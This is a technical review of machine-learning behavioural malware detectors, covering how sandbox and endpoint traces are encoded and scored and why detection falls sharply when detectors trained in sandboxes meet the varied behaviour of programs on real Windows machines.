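# Variable program behaviour and learned malware detectors: security risks and countermeasures

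## How behavioural malware detectors work and where they sit

Malware is software that harms the computer it runs on or the people who use it, for example by stealing passwords, encrypting files for ransom, or giving an attacker control of the machine. Security software can recognise malware through static analysis, which examines the file without running it, or through dynamic or behavioural analysis, which runs the program and records what it does. A behavioural malware detector is a machine-learning model that takes this record and outputs a score for how likely the program is to be malicious.

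Behaviour is useful evidence because files are easy to change. Malware authors can repackage an old program into a file that no longer matches any known pattern, and *Neurlux* (Jindal, Salls and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier finding that more than half of new malware consists of such repackaged versions. What the program does when it runs is harder to disguise. But the same program often behaves differently on different machines and on different days, so what a detector learns from one run may not hold for the next.

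A *sample* is a single executable program, which researchers identify by the hash of its file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. A *trace* is the recorded list of actions from one run of a sample. A *sandbox* is a controlled machine on which analysts run samples to record their behaviour, and an *endpoint* is a real user's or organisation's computer that runs security software. Sandbox traces are plentiful, but endpoint traces are scarce because only a vendor with a large base of consenting customers can collect them. Most of what is publicly known about endpoint traces comes from a single collection that an antivirus vendor recorded on Windows machines in 2018. Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues first analysed it in *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2021). Kaya, Chen and colleagues later used it to test detectors in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved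 Problem* (2024), and knew of no other suitable endpoint collection.

### One file through the pipeline

Vendors keep the details of their products secret, but their public documents describe a common order of checks for an unknown program, such as an email attachment. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built an open imitation of this sequence, which at least provides figures for each step.

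The system first checks the file against a blocklist of byte patterns (signatures) from known malware and an allowlist of hashes of known benign programs. Ponte and colleagues used 2,648 hashes and 236 patterns, after discarding every pattern that matched a benign training file. This check takes hundredths of a second and correctly classified about 13% of their test files.

If nothing matches, a static model computes features from the file, such as its headers, the system functions it imports and the statistics of its bytes, and outputs a probability $p$ that it is malware. Given a small number $\delta$, the system declares the file benign if $p \le \delta$, declares it malicious if $p \ge 1-\delta$, and otherwise forwards it to the behavioural stage. In the configurations that use these two cut-offs, the static model decided about 80% of the test files. Ponte and colleagues also ran a version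 with one cut-off, which stops suspected malware and forwards everything else. Nearly every benign program then went on to the behavioural stage, and the average decision took more than four seconds, roughly ten times as long as with two cut-offs. This version was slower because running a program in their emulator (software that imitates Windows) takes about 8.1 seconds, compared with about 0.26 seconds to extract static features.

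So the behavioural detector receives the files left over from earlier checks, and these are unusual. In the 2018 endpoint collection, 23.8% of the malware test samples belonged to no family that antivirus engines could name, against 4.8% in the public malware collections that Kaya and colleagues used for comparison. The benign files are awkward too. Microsoft was their most common publisher, and 98% of the Microsoft files were patches for its antivirus, Windows Defender, which make sensitive changes to the machine. A test on an ordinary malware repository therefore measures performance on an easier task than the detector faces in the field.

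### Why the program runs before the verdict

Running the attachment in a sandbox before releasing it would be safer, but a sandbox run usually takes one to two minutes, excluding upload and queueing. Kaya and colleagues call the delay unacceptable whether the sandbox is in the cloud or on the customer's premises, and *Nebula* (Trizna, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) puts the decision time of endpoint products at milliseconds. Some products do hold files briefly. Microsoft documents a default block of 10 seconds while Defender queries its cloud service about a suspicious file, and Tenable's *Configure extended cloud check* gives the maximum as 60 seconds. During that time, the cloud service applies heuristics, machine learning and automated analysis, according to Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight*.

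This is a judgement about what users will tolerate, and a cautious organisation could choose to wait. Waiting would not remove the deeper problem that the sandbox is a separate machine, and the program may behave differently on the user's machine.

In practice, the program runs on the user's computer while the security software records its behaviour. If it is malware, the infection has already begun, and the remedy is to kill the process, quarantine files and undo as much of the damage as possible. Products can also split detection between the user's machine and the cloud. Microsoft says that in Defender, a suspicious sequence of behaviour on the machine triggers further models in the cloud. The detectors that Kaya and colleagues tested take the whole trace as input, so they can classify a program only after it has ended. The measured rates are therefore an upper bound for a detector meant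 to stop ransomware before it encrypts anything, because that detector has less behaviour to analyse.

### From trace to score

Windows offers many system calls that achieve the same thing, so Avllazagaj and colleagues work with *actions*, which are high-level operations such as creating a file, each with parameters that specify the target. An average trace in their data has about 150 actions, of which 39 create files. Many of the rest concern the registry (Windows' database of settings) or mutexes (named locks that a program can use to ensure only one copy of it runs).

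Here is a short invented trace, from the updater of an imaginary photo editor:

1. create file `C:\Users\Maria\AppData\Local\Temp\upd_83afba.log`
2. create mutex `PhotoDeskUpdate`
3. create registry key `HKCU\Software\PhotoDesk\Update`
4. create file `C:\Program Files\PhotoDesk\lang\fr.dll`
5. create process `photodesk.exe`
6. delete registry key `HKCU\Software\PhotoDesk\Update`

Nothing here is alarming, and malware does every one of these things as well. Whatever signal exists lies in the names and the combinations.

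Software first cleans each path by splitting it into tokens, converting them to lower case, removing punctuation, and replacing any hashes, user names or machine identifiers it finds with placeholders. Kaya and colleagues then kept the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the training traces and replaced every other token with a generic marker for rare names. In the example, this process removes "Maria" and "83afba" and keeps "photodesk" only if enough training traces contain it. Replacing rare tokens loses less useful information than it may seem to, because many paths occur only once. Trizna and colleagues counted more than 6,000 distinct file paths in one dataset even after cleaning, and only about 400 occurred more than once.

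The model needs numbers, and Kaya and colleagues tested three ways of producing them. The simplest is a bag of n-grams, after Karbab and Debbabi (2018), in *MalDy*, who treated a behaviour report as a bag of words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ neighbouring tokens; here $n=2$. A hash function $h$ assigns each pair of tokens to one of $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ slots, and the trace becomes a vector of counts:

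$$x_k = \text{number of pairs } (t,t') \text{ in the trace with } h(t,t') = k.$$

In the example, the pair "software, photodesk" counts twice, from actions 3 and 6, and "local, temp" counts once. If the pairs come from within each action, shuffling the six actions doesn't change the vector. Jindal and colleagues object to bag-of-words models for this reason, arguing that such models use frequencies and ignore context.

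Their own design, Neurlux, combines convolution with attention. Each token becomes a vector of 256 numbers, and filters slide along the trace to pick up short local patterns. A recurrent network then passes over the result forwards and backwards, giving a vector $h_t$ for each position $t$. Attention decides how much each position counts:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot c)}{\sum_s \exp(u_s \cdot c)}, \qquad r = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t,$$

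where $u_t$ is a transformed copy of $h_t$ and training sets the vector $c$. The weights add up to one. A trained model might put most of the weight on the new process in action 5 and almost none on the log file.

Nebula, a model by Trizna and colleagues, uses self-attention, the mechanism behind large language models. It recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture of all the others, so the deletion in action 6 can connect directly to the creation in action 3 however much happens in between. However, this limits the length of the input, and Ponte and colleagues ran Nebula with at most 512 tokens. The six actions above take nearly thirty tokens, and at that rate an average endpoint trace would need about 700. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) criticise the resulting truncation and instead give the full text of sandbox reports to a large language model, which writes detection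 rules from them. More sophisticated models have not reliably done better so far, and on endpoint traces the pair-counting model did best of the three.

### Thresholds and error rates

Whatever the encoding, the detector outputs a score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the product flags the program if $f(x) \ge \tau$ for some threshold $\tau$. If the photo updater scores 0.30, the product flags it at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.5.

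The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of malware that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign programs that it flags. Raising the threshold $\tau$ lowers both, so neither means much alone. The usual measure is therefore *TPR at 1% FPR*, the share of malware flagged when the threshold is set so that 1% of the benign test programs score above it. Random guessing at the same FPR would catch 1% of the malware.

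An FPR of 1% is high when most programs are benign. If a detector with a 95% TPR and a 1% FPR scans 10,000 benign programs and 100 malicious ones, it catches 95 of the malicious programs and raises 100 false alarms, so more than half its alarms are wrong. Saul and colleagues found that a language model on its own caught 96.2% of malware from sandbox reports, but judged it impractical because it also flagged 8.8% of benign files. Trizna and colleagues compare models at an FPR of 0.1%.

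On endpoints, one sample may have hundreds of traces, and the detector may flag some and pass others. Kaya and colleagues therefore picked one trace at random for each sample, normally from the 24 hours after the sample first appeared, computed the TPR, and averaged over 100 such draws. This is a fair measure, but a TPR of 50% could mean either that the detector always catches the same half of the samples or that it catches every sample half the time. By this measure, all three designs exceed 90% on traces from the sandbox that supplied their training data but reach at most about 50% on endpoint traces.

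### Where the labels come from

Calculating either rate requires knowing which programs are malicious, but usually nobody has checked by hand. Instead, researchers submit the file or its hash to VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 70 antivirus engines, and count how many report malware. Kaya and colleagues label a sample as malware if more than five do.

The number of engines that must flag a file before it counts as malware is a convention that varies between studies. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues surveyed 115 papers and found that 50 required only one engine, while 15 set a fixed minimum of five or more. They also followed 14,423 files for over a year. Engines often changed their labels, and more than half of the changes were reversed the next day. Some groups of engines tended to change labels together, so six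 detections may represent fewer than six independent judgements. Thresholds between 2 and 15 still worked well in their tests as long as the benign files were not obfuscated.

The programs left for a behavioural detector often have detection counts near the threshold for being labelled malware. Of 19 training samples from Roblox, a legitimate game platform, six had more than five detections and were therefore labelled malware; none of the 29 Roblox test samples were. Kaya and colleagues report that old and recent labels agree for 97% of their endpoint training samples, but they could find old labels for only about a quarter of those samples. Some programs also fit neither class. Avllazagaj and colleagues keep a separate category for potentially unwanted programs (PUPs), such as adware, which are unwelcome but not clearly malware.

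Labels are assigned to files, but the detector learns from traces, so researchers give every trace of a sample that sample's label. If a piece of malware finds its remote server down, it may write a log file and quit, and that harmless trace still enters the training data as malware. To measure how often this happens, Kaya and colleagues searched traces of the Wannacry ransomware for known signs of compromise and found at least one in 97.7% of the endpoint traces. They chose Wannacry because it is well documented, and malware that depends more on a remote server could well show such signs in fewer traces. They also defend copying the label, arguing that malware that runs is dangerous whether or not it succeeds. That seems right for a vendor deciding whether to remove the file, but it means the model has to classify a trace as malware even when the trace may contain no malicious behaviour.

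### Variation, drift and manipulation

A detector can fail on a trace unlike those it learned from, and three different causes produce such traces.

*Behaviour variability* is variation in what a single sample does. On a laptop without an internet connection, the photo updater might write its log, create its mutex and stop. The file and its hash are the same, and nobody intended to deceive anyone. Changes over time also count if the file stays the same. Avllazagaj and colleagues describe a coin miner that created up to 14 temporary files on some machines until 18 January 2018 and then stopped creating them.

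*Concept drift* is a change in the population of samples over time, as new malware families appear, old ones die out, and benign software changes. It would degrade a detector, typically over months, even if every sample behaved identically on every run. Kaya and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance fell by more than half in two years. Drift is one form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Moving a detector from sandbox traces to endpoint traces is another form, and performance drops immediately. Kaya and colleagues applied a standard drift detector, tuned to reject 10% of traces from the familiar sandbox, to a sandbox-trained model. It rejected 53% of the malware traces from endpoints and 39% of the benign ones. In earlier studies of drift, the rejected samples were mostly malware, so the benign figure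 suggests that the change of machine matters as well as the evolution of malware.

*Manipulation* means that an adversary changes the trace to change the verdict, for instance by adding actions only to lower the score. Kaya and colleagues expect their models to be vulnerable to this but did not test it. Ponte and colleagues attacked only the earlier stages of their pipeline because they lacked stable public tools for attacking the behavioural stage. Researchers can measure how often ordinary variation occurs, but an adversary looks for the worst case, so good average accuracy over ordinary runs is weak evidence of safety against manipulation.

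In sandbox evasion, malware withholds its malicious actions when it detects that it is being analysed. The intent is hostile, but in the data the evasion looks like any other difference between two runs of one sample. An analyst comparing a short sandbox trace with a long endpoint trace often cannot tell from the traces alone whether the program recognised the sandbox or merely failed to find a network.

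## How much one program's behaviour varies between machines and over time

To judge whether a difference between two traces is cause for concern, an analyst needs to know how much runs of that file normally differ. Measuring this takes many runs of each file on ordinary computers. Researchers had known for more than a decade that malware could behave differently under another version of Windows, or after its operators sent it new instructions, but they had seen this in laboratories and did not know how common it was on real machines. Avllazagaj and colleagues were the first to measure this, using the 2018 endpoint collection.

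### What the 2018 collection contains

The collection holds 7.6 million traces from 5.4 million Windows machines in more than 100 countries. The United States supplied 48% of the data and China 14%, and more than half of the machines ran Windows 7. People started the programs themselves during ordinary use.

The researchers looked up the hashes on VirusTotal in August 2019. They labelled a sample benign if no engine flagged it. For the others they used AVClass, a tool that condenses the names different engines give a file into one label. The resulting dataset had 2,424 malware samples with 1.1 million traces, 1,621 PUPs with 2 million traces, and 22,443 benign samples with 4.5 million traces. The researchers required every sample to have run on at least 10 machines so that they could accurately measure how much its behaviour varied, and 85% of the samples ran on between 10 and 100.

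The main results compare these three classes, so they depend on the labels. When Kaya and colleagues reprocessed the same collection and applied their rule of more than five detections, they got about 900 malware samples and 25,000 benign ones. At least 1,500 of the original malware samples must have changed class or dropped out. The variability figures below use the 2019 labels, whose malware class probably includes a fair amount of software that antivirus engines disagree about.

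### Measuring the spread

Avllazagaj and colleagues count the actions in each trace of a sample and ask how widely the counts spread. They illustrate the choice of measure with one sample of AutoPico, a tool for pirating Windows, which has 62 traces. A normal run creates four files: two logs, a library and a driver. In six runs the program failed to work properly and created only the logs. In four others it created the same logs over and over, possibly once for every registry key it changed. In ascending order, the numbers of file creations are

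$$\underbrace{2,\dots,2}_{6\text{ runs}},\quad \underbrace{4,\dots,4}_{52\text{ runs}},\quad 17,\ 19,\ 19,\ 20.$$

The *interquartile range* (IQR) is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles:

$$\mathrm{IQR} = Q_{75} - Q_{25}.$$

The 25th percentile is the 16th value in the list and the 75th is the 47th. Both are 4, so the IQR is 0. The standard deviation is about 3.7, nearly as large as the usual number of files, but most of that comes from the four highest values, and without them it falls to 0.61. The standard deviation uses squared distances from the mean, so the run with 20 file creations contributes about 400 times as much to it as a run with four. The IQR uses only the order of the values, so it would still be 0 if the highest value were 20,000.

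Because the IQR is robust to outliers, it misses the ten of the 62 AutoPico runs, about one in six, that did something unusual. The researchers therefore also computed the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which is still 0 for AutoPico, and between the 1st and 99th, which is 17. Before computing their results, they removed exact repeats (the same action with the same parameter), which should remove most outliers like those produced by AutoPico's repeated logs.

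Counts miss one kind of variation entirely. A program that creates four files on every machine, with new random names each time, has an IQR of 0. For the parameters of the actions, such as file names and registry keys, the study uses the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of values that two sets share by the number of values that occur in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

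The Jaccard index $J$ is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If AutoPico's logs have the same names everywhere, a failed run and a normal run share two file names out of four, so $J = 2/4 = 0.5$. If all four files had random names, two normal runs would have $J = 0$.

When the index covers all of a sample's traces at once, a value counts as shared only if every trace contains it. AutoPico created its library in at least 52 of 62 runs, but the six failed runs are enough to remove the library from the shared set. The index can therefore be 0 across many machines even when some names recur on most of them.

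### Differences between machines

To separate the effects of machine and time, Avllazagaj and colleagues first compared only runs of the same sample within a week of each other. The table gives the IQR of the median sample in each class and the share of samples whose IQR for all actions exceeds five.

| | Malware | PUP | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQR, all actions | 59 | 19.25 | 8 |
| IQR, file creations | 33.9 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
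| IQR, registry modifications | 7.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Samples with an IQR above 5 | 92% | 77% | 57% |

For half of the malware samples, then, a run at the 75th percentile has at least 59 more actions than a run at the 25th, a large difference when the average trace has about 150. (An appendix table in the paper gives 39 instead of 59 for malware, with almost the same figures for the other classes. The main text uses 59 throughout. With either number, malware varies about twice as much as PUPs or more.)

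File creations make up more than half of the malware figure. This does not appear to be because malware creates more files. Among traces with at least one file creation, malware averages 25 of them, benign software 27 and PUPs 60, yet PUPs vary far less than malware. This comparison is rough because the averages are taken over traces, where widely used samples dominate, while the table's figures are taken over samples.

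Benign programs vary too, with an IQR above zero for 83% of them. Malware varies more than the other classes across typical runs, but the gap narrows when the measure includes rarer runs. When variability is measured as the distance between the 1st and 99th percentiles, the malware distribution becomes hard to distinguish from those of benign programs and PUPs, and a few PUPs have more extreme outliers than any malware.

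The parameters vary even more. For a typical sample of any class, the Jaccard index across machines is 0 for every type of parameter except file extensions, which means that no complete file name, path, mutex name or command occurs in all of the traces. This is partly because the researchers compared complete values at this step, without removing machine-specific details. The photo updater's log file would count as different on every computer because its path contains the user's name. A detector that first cleans and splits the paths can find more similarity between traces than a Jaccard index of 0 suggests, and a handful of machines is enough to reveal most of the stable parts.

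The classes differ more clearly in the number of distinct names. The median IQR for distinct file names is 25 for malware, 2 for PUPs and 1 for benign programs. The variation was large enough that, in a test of automatic grouping, a third of the malware samples had traces in more than one group.

Kaya and colleagues also compared the same traces by *normalised compression distance*, which reflects how much space a compression program saves by storing two traces together. It runs from about 0 for identical traces to about 1 for unrelated ones. They pooled all the traces of a malware family or a benign publisher and averaged the distance over pairs. For the Wannacry ransomware the average was 0.11 in one sandbox, 0.16 in another and 0.44 between endpoints. For the browser publisher Opera it was at most 0.07 within a sandbox and 0.69 between endpoints.

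By this measure, endpoint traces from the two benign publishers differ more than those from the three malware families, which seems to contradict the 2021 result. But the pooled traces come from different files, and a publisher may release very different programs, so the distances mix variation within a sample with variation between samples. The distances are better evidence that a single sandbox fails to show most of the variation in both benign software and malware.

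### Differences over time on one machine

There is less data on how behaviour changes over time, because most malware soon stops running. One coin miner, first seen on 5 April 2018, ran 47 times on 35 machines in its first week, 18 times in the second and 7 times in the third, and then disappeared from the data. Avllazagaj and colleagues could compare a first run with one in the following week for 607 malware samples, a quarter of the total. By the fourth week, only 102 samples were left.

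After one week, malware traces were missing an average of six actions that had appeared in the earlier run, far fewer than the number that differed between machines. However, one sample lost 219 actions on one machine. New actions were rarer, averaging about one a week, but on the machine where each sample changed most, half of the malware samples had more than three new actions and one had 63. PUPs and benign programs had fewer missing actions and fewer new ones than malware.

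Malware that still ran after the first week gained fewer new actions. This could mean that malware settles down, or that the samples that survived into the later comparisons were steadier from the start. The detection counts are weak evidence for the second explanation, since samples that varied most over time had more VirusTotal detections in November 2019 than samples that varied least. Based on two cases, the researchers suggest that the most variable samples are those that depend on a remote server.

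The contrast between malware and benign software is sharper in the parameters. This table gives the median Jaccard index between a sample's first week and the next on the same machine.

| Parameter | Malware | PUP | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| File name | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Path of modified registry key | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Mutex name | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Command that starts a process | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

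Benign programs mostly use the same file and registry locations over time on a given computer, though these locations differ between computers. Some of the variation between computers comes from the user's name, which doesn't change from week to week. At least half of the malware samples reuse none of their file names or registry paths.

The median benign program keeps only half of its file names over time, so the paper's summary that benign parameters do not vary at all is too strong. The summary does hold for the steadier benign programs, since every benign value is 1.0 at the 75th percentile. At the same percentile, the index for malware is 0.8 for file names and 0.7 for mutexes, so a substantial minority of malware also does much the same thing each time.

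### Why the same file behaves differently

The evidence on causes comes from individual cases that the researchers examined by hand. The study was not designed to establish causes, and nobody knows how much of the variation each cause explains.

Some malware adapts to the operating system and to the rights it has on the machine. The Ramnit worm uses an old flaw in Windows 7 to gain administrator rights, but only where the flaw exists and the worm doesn't already have those rights. It creates many mutexes in those runs. The lead author's blog post, *Analysing malware variability in the real world*, compares a Ramnit trace with about 50 mutex creations to one with none. Across all of the sample's traces, the mutexes produce an IQR of 34. This explanation is partly inferred from published accounts of the worm and the flaw, but it fits the machines on which the long traces occurred. An analyst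 who ran Ramnit only in a Windows 7 sandbox, a popular choice at the time, could easily take the mutexes for its signature and then miss the worm on most users' machines.

Other differences arise when a run fails, as in AutoPico's six short runs. A missing component or a computer that shuts down halfway through also cuts a run short. The contents of the disk affect trace length too, since malware that infects every file in a folder will produce a very long trace on a machine where that folder is unusually full.

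Random names change the parameters of a program's actions but not the number of actions. One sample of the Glupteba malware created about the same number of files on each machine, with an IQR of 0, but no file name occurred on all of them, so the Jaccard index was also 0. Its mutexes had an IQR of 2 and a Jaccard index of 0.2. Two mutexes appeared on only half of the machines, while another, with a fixed name that looks random, appeared on all of them. A detection rule based on this mutex would have worked on every machine, but no rule based on a single file name would have. Glupteba is therefore an exception to the finding that machines share no complete parameter values, which applies only to typical samples.

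Much malware takes instructions or downloads components from a remote server, and its behaviour changes when the server does. Around the second week of April 2018, a version of Kuaizip, which the engines classed as malware, stopped being able to fetch the programs it used to install, though it still carried out its actions on the local machine. A program can also gain behaviour. One remote-access tool created five libraries and an executable until mid-March, and from 3 April it created seven more libraries and three more executables. Two traces of DarkComet, another remote-access tool, differ in both registry keys and files, probably because its operators had sent new commands, though the traces do not record the commands.

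A program's behaviour can also depend on its user. In its first week, one malware sample created files named after Microsoft Office, a PDF editor or AutoCAD, depending on the machine. A week later those files had gone and nearly every machine downloaded the same few programs. The researchers think that users may have chosen the first set of downloads, while the second happened silently. Kaya and colleagues describe two clearer examples from benign software. RobloxLauncher either downloads a long list of images and sounds or starts a process that is presumably the game, depending partly on what the user clicks. OperaPatcher updates a browser without involving the user, and its traces are almost the same on every machine.

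A program's second run on a machine can differ from its first because the first run changed the machine. Malware often installs itself once, creating files and registry keys that it does not need to create again. The antivirus product had not yet identified these samples, so nobody had cleaned the machines between runs. One-time installation would explain why malware loses about six actions after a week and gains only one. It could account for a good part of the change over time that the study measures, but not for the new actions.

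Sandbox evasion adds to this variation. Earlier research had concentrated on evasion, but Tudor Dumitraș, one of the study's authors, stressed the other causes in an interview for CyberWire's *Malware sometimes changes its behavior* (2021). Even an analyst who defeated every attempt at evasion would see only part of what a sample does in the field. Behaviour can also vary without any malicious purpose. Dumitraș gave the example of Windows Update, which installs different things on different computers because their earlier patches differ.

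### How far the figures reach

All of these numbers describe the customers of one antivirus vendor in 2018. People who install such a product and agree to share data may be more careful than average and so meet different threats. *Analysing malware variability in the real world* says that variability has probably grown since 2018 because malware has become more evasive. That is plausible, but some of the variation must have shrunk, because Ramnit's long traces come from a flaw in Windows 7, which few people still use.

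The collection covers only Windows programs and contains no network events. Avllazagaj and colleagues expect network behaviour to vary even more than the actions they measured. The lack of network events also weakens the evidence about why behaviour varies, because the traces show that a download failed to arrive but not what the server did.

The choice of samples is harder to judge. The data exclude programs that the product's earlier checks had recognised, but a behavioural detector never has to classify those. Requiring at least 10 machines per sample also excludes malware that creates a new file for each victim, along with most narrowly targeted attacks. The study uses only runs that ended normally, which leaves out programs the product stopped as soon as it recognised them as malicious. The traces therefore over-represent malware that did nothing blatant enough for the product to stop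 it, and the effect on the variability figures is unknown.

No later study appears to have repeated the measurement with many traces of each sample from real machines. The closest is *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which collected logs from users of two business security services, about 5,000 on Windows and 10,000 on Linux. It calculated the share of each process's log entries that was unknown. On one real machine, about 20% of processes had only unknown entries, and in about 65%, less than a fifth of the entries were unknown. In a widely used test dataset from DARPA, the US defence research agency, more than 96% of processes were below one fifth. Real computers therefore still produce far more unfamiliar behaviour than test data do. But the study did not compare runs of the same file on different machines, so it cannot update the 2018 figures.

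Some new research still observes each sample in a single environment. In *What Malware Actually Does*, Andam, Grant and Kaabouch (2026) ran 6,835 malware samples on one Windows 10 virtual machine, which they reset to the same state before each run. Only 1,793 samples did enough to analyse. These included 61 of the 65 samples from the Vidar family, which steals passwords and other data, but none of the 200 from the Phorpiex family. The Phorpiex samples briefly checked their environment and stopped within seconds. Without runs on other machines, there is no way to know how many of the roughly 5,000 discarded samples would have been active on a user's computer.

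## How variation between runs becomes a wrong verdict

Two runs of a program can differ by dozens of actions and still get the same verdict, as long as both score on the same side of the detector's threshold. Measuring how often the verdict changes requires trained detectors and traces from real machines. Kaya and colleagues made the first measurement of this kind. They trained detectors on sandbox traces or on the 2018 endpoint traces and recorded how much malware each one caught on users' computers.

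### How the study worked

The study used the pair-counting model, Neurlux and Nebula. Samples first seen before 1 April 2018 went into the training set and later ones into the test set. A detector in use has to classify programs that appeared after its training, whereas a random split would have let the models train on samples newer than some of those in the test set. The endpoint training set held about 500 malware and 16,500 benign samples, and the test set held about 400 malware and 8,100 benign samples.

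Sandbox traces from the same period were harder to get. Running 2018 malware in a sandbox today would produce different traces, because many of the servers it relied on no longer exist. Kaya and colleagues instead listed samples from public collections of the time and downloaded the behaviour reports that two commercial sandboxes had shared on VirusTotal. They discarded any report dated more than six months after the sample first appeared. One sandbox belongs to Tencent, a Chinese technology company, and the other to VirusTotal itself. The Tencent training data contained 46,400 malware samples, about ninety times as many as the endpoint training data.

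The antivirus product recorded fewer kinds of action than the sandboxes, so the researchers cut the sandbox traces down to the kinds that all the sources shared. To check whether this had put the sandbox-trained models at a disadvantage, they trained a pair-counting model on fuller Tencent traces with a larger vocabulary. Its TPR rose from 95.0% to 97.8% on Tencent traces but fell from 60.7% to 53.4% on VirusTotal's. The extra detail apparently helped the model fit Tencent's sandbox without making it better at recognising malware elsewhere.

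### How much detection falls

The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR for each design, using the results that Kaya and colleagues obtained before they tried any remedies.

| Training traces | Test traces | Pair counting | Neurlux | Nebula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent sandbox | Tencent sandbox | 95.0% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Tencent sandbox | VirusTotal sandbox | 70.4% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Tencent sandbox | Endpoints | 16.7% | 10.2% | 8.3% |
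| VirusTotal sandbox | VirusTotal sandbox | 92.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| VirusTotal sandbox | Tencent sandbox | 48.5% | 31.8% | 32.7% |
| VirusTotal sandbox | Endpoints | 17.3% | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | 49.5% | 43.5% | 42.8% |

A detector that catches about 95% of malware in the sandbox where it was trained catches about 17% on users' machines. Training on traces from users' machines raises detection there to about 49%. Performance also drops sharply when a detector is trained in one sandbox and tested in the other, so part of the problem occurs even without real users.

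The models can still partly tell malware from benign software. The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen malware sample scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing would give 50%. The pair-counting model's AUC is 99% within Tencent's sandbox, 78% when the Tencent-trained model moves to endpoints, and 88% when the model trains on endpoint traces. The AUC can be 78% while the TPR is 17% because a small number of benign programs score as high as most of the malware, and the threshold has to sit above nearly all of those benign programs.

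Products in live use may need an FPR far below 1%. Trizna (2026), in *Behavioral machine learning methods for adversarially robust threat detection at operational constraints*, describes a classifier that must keep its FPR at or below one in a million because live endpoints send so much data. The 2018 collection, with 8,100 benign test samples, is far too small to measure TPR at such a threshold, but TPR could only be lower there than at an FPR of 1%.

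With about 400 malware samples, the table's 49.5% figure has a margin of error of roughly five points either way from chance alone, and the 16.7% figure has a margin of nearly four. The true margins are probably wider, because samples from one family tend to succeed or fail together. Differences of a few points between designs therefore mean little, but errors of this size could not account for a drop from 95% to 17%.

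The researchers also chose their models using the test data, because they had too little endpoint malware to set some aside for this purpose. In each setting, they trained more than a hundred configurations and averaged the results of the 20 that did best on that setting's test set. This overstates how well the detectors would work in practice. A vendor with only Tencent traces would have to pick the models that did best on those traces, and those models caught 11.2% of endpoint malware instead of 16.7%.

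Good results in the sandbox used for training can even be a bad sign. Among the pair-counting models trained on VirusTotal's traces, the ranking by TPR in that sandbox had a correlation of −0.46 with the ranking on endpoints, so the versions that did better in the sandbox tended to do worse on endpoints. Their ranking in Tencent's sandbox, which was not used to train them, had a correlation of 0.39 with the endpoint ranking. Across the three designs and two training sandboxes, the ranking in the unfamiliar sandbox predicted the endpoint ranking better in five of six cases.

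### How much of the fall comes from harder malware

Some of the drop must come from the samples themselves, because earlier checks leave the endpoint detector with harder files than those in public collections. To estimate how much, Kaya and colleagues tested the Tencent-trained model on its Tencent test traces, changing only the mix of malware so that each family had the same share as in the endpoint test set. The TPR fell from 93.2% to 63.2%. (The baseline is 93.2% rather than 95.0% because this comparison uses the versions that did best on endpoints.) The test used no endpoint traces, so behaviour on users' machines cannot explain this 30-point fall.

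Much of the difficulty comes from malware that antivirus engines cannot assign to a family. Even in the sandbox, the model caught only 38.4% of it, compared with 95.6% of the rest. Raising this malware's share of the test set from 4.8% to the 23.8% seen on endpoints would, by simple arithmetic, lower the TPR to about 82%. The remaining 19 points of the drop come from the named families, because those that reach endpoints are harder to detect than those that are most common in public collections.

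After this adjustment, the sandbox-trained model still scores 46.5 points higher in the sandbox than on endpoints, where it achieves 16.7%. For a model trained on endpoint traces, the corresponding difference is 13.7 points. The mix of malware accounts for 30 of the about 44 points lost by the endpoint-trained model, but only 30 of the about 76 lost by the sandbox-trained model. Kaya and colleagues' conclusion that the mix explains most of the loss is therefore right only for the endpoint-trained model.

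Behaviour variability is the obvious candidate for what remains, but other causes are mixed in with it:

- **Missing families.** Only 30 families occur in both the endpoint and the Tencent test sets, and they cover 169 of the roughly 400 endpoint malware samples. The Chindo family makes up 9.0% of endpoint malware and is essentially absent from Tencent's. Reweighting cannot add families that are not there.
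- **Harder variants.** Two samples of the same family can differ in difficulty. The endpoint samples had already passed one vendor's static checks, which many samples in public collections would have failed.
- **Benign programs.** The experiment changed only the malware. Endpoint detectors also meet more benign programs that resemble malware, which pushes up the threshold and lowers the TPR.
- **Interactions.** The causes need not add up. A family that is hard to recognise in a sandbox may be the one whose behaviour changes most on a user's machine, and then the size of each share depends on which cause one removes first.

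A cleaner test would run the endpoint samples in the sandboxes and compare the verdicts. The researchers could not do this because the collection contains traces but not the program files, and they could find fewer than 10% of the files elsewhere.

The 13.7-point difference is the least certain part because it also reflects the amount of training data. The endpoint-trained model learned from about 500 malware samples and the sandbox-trained one from 46,400. When Kaya and colleagues trained on a quarter, a half and all of the endpoint samples, the TPR was 35%, 41% and 46% (these runs used fewer traces per sample than the main result). Each doubling of the data added five or six points. At that rate, closing the 13.7-point difference would take about seven times as much data, which a large vendor probably has. Reaching a TPR of 95% would take more than 500 times as much, even if the gains did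 not shrink further. The researchers therefore have good reason to doubt that more data alone would bring endpoint detection up to the sandbox level.

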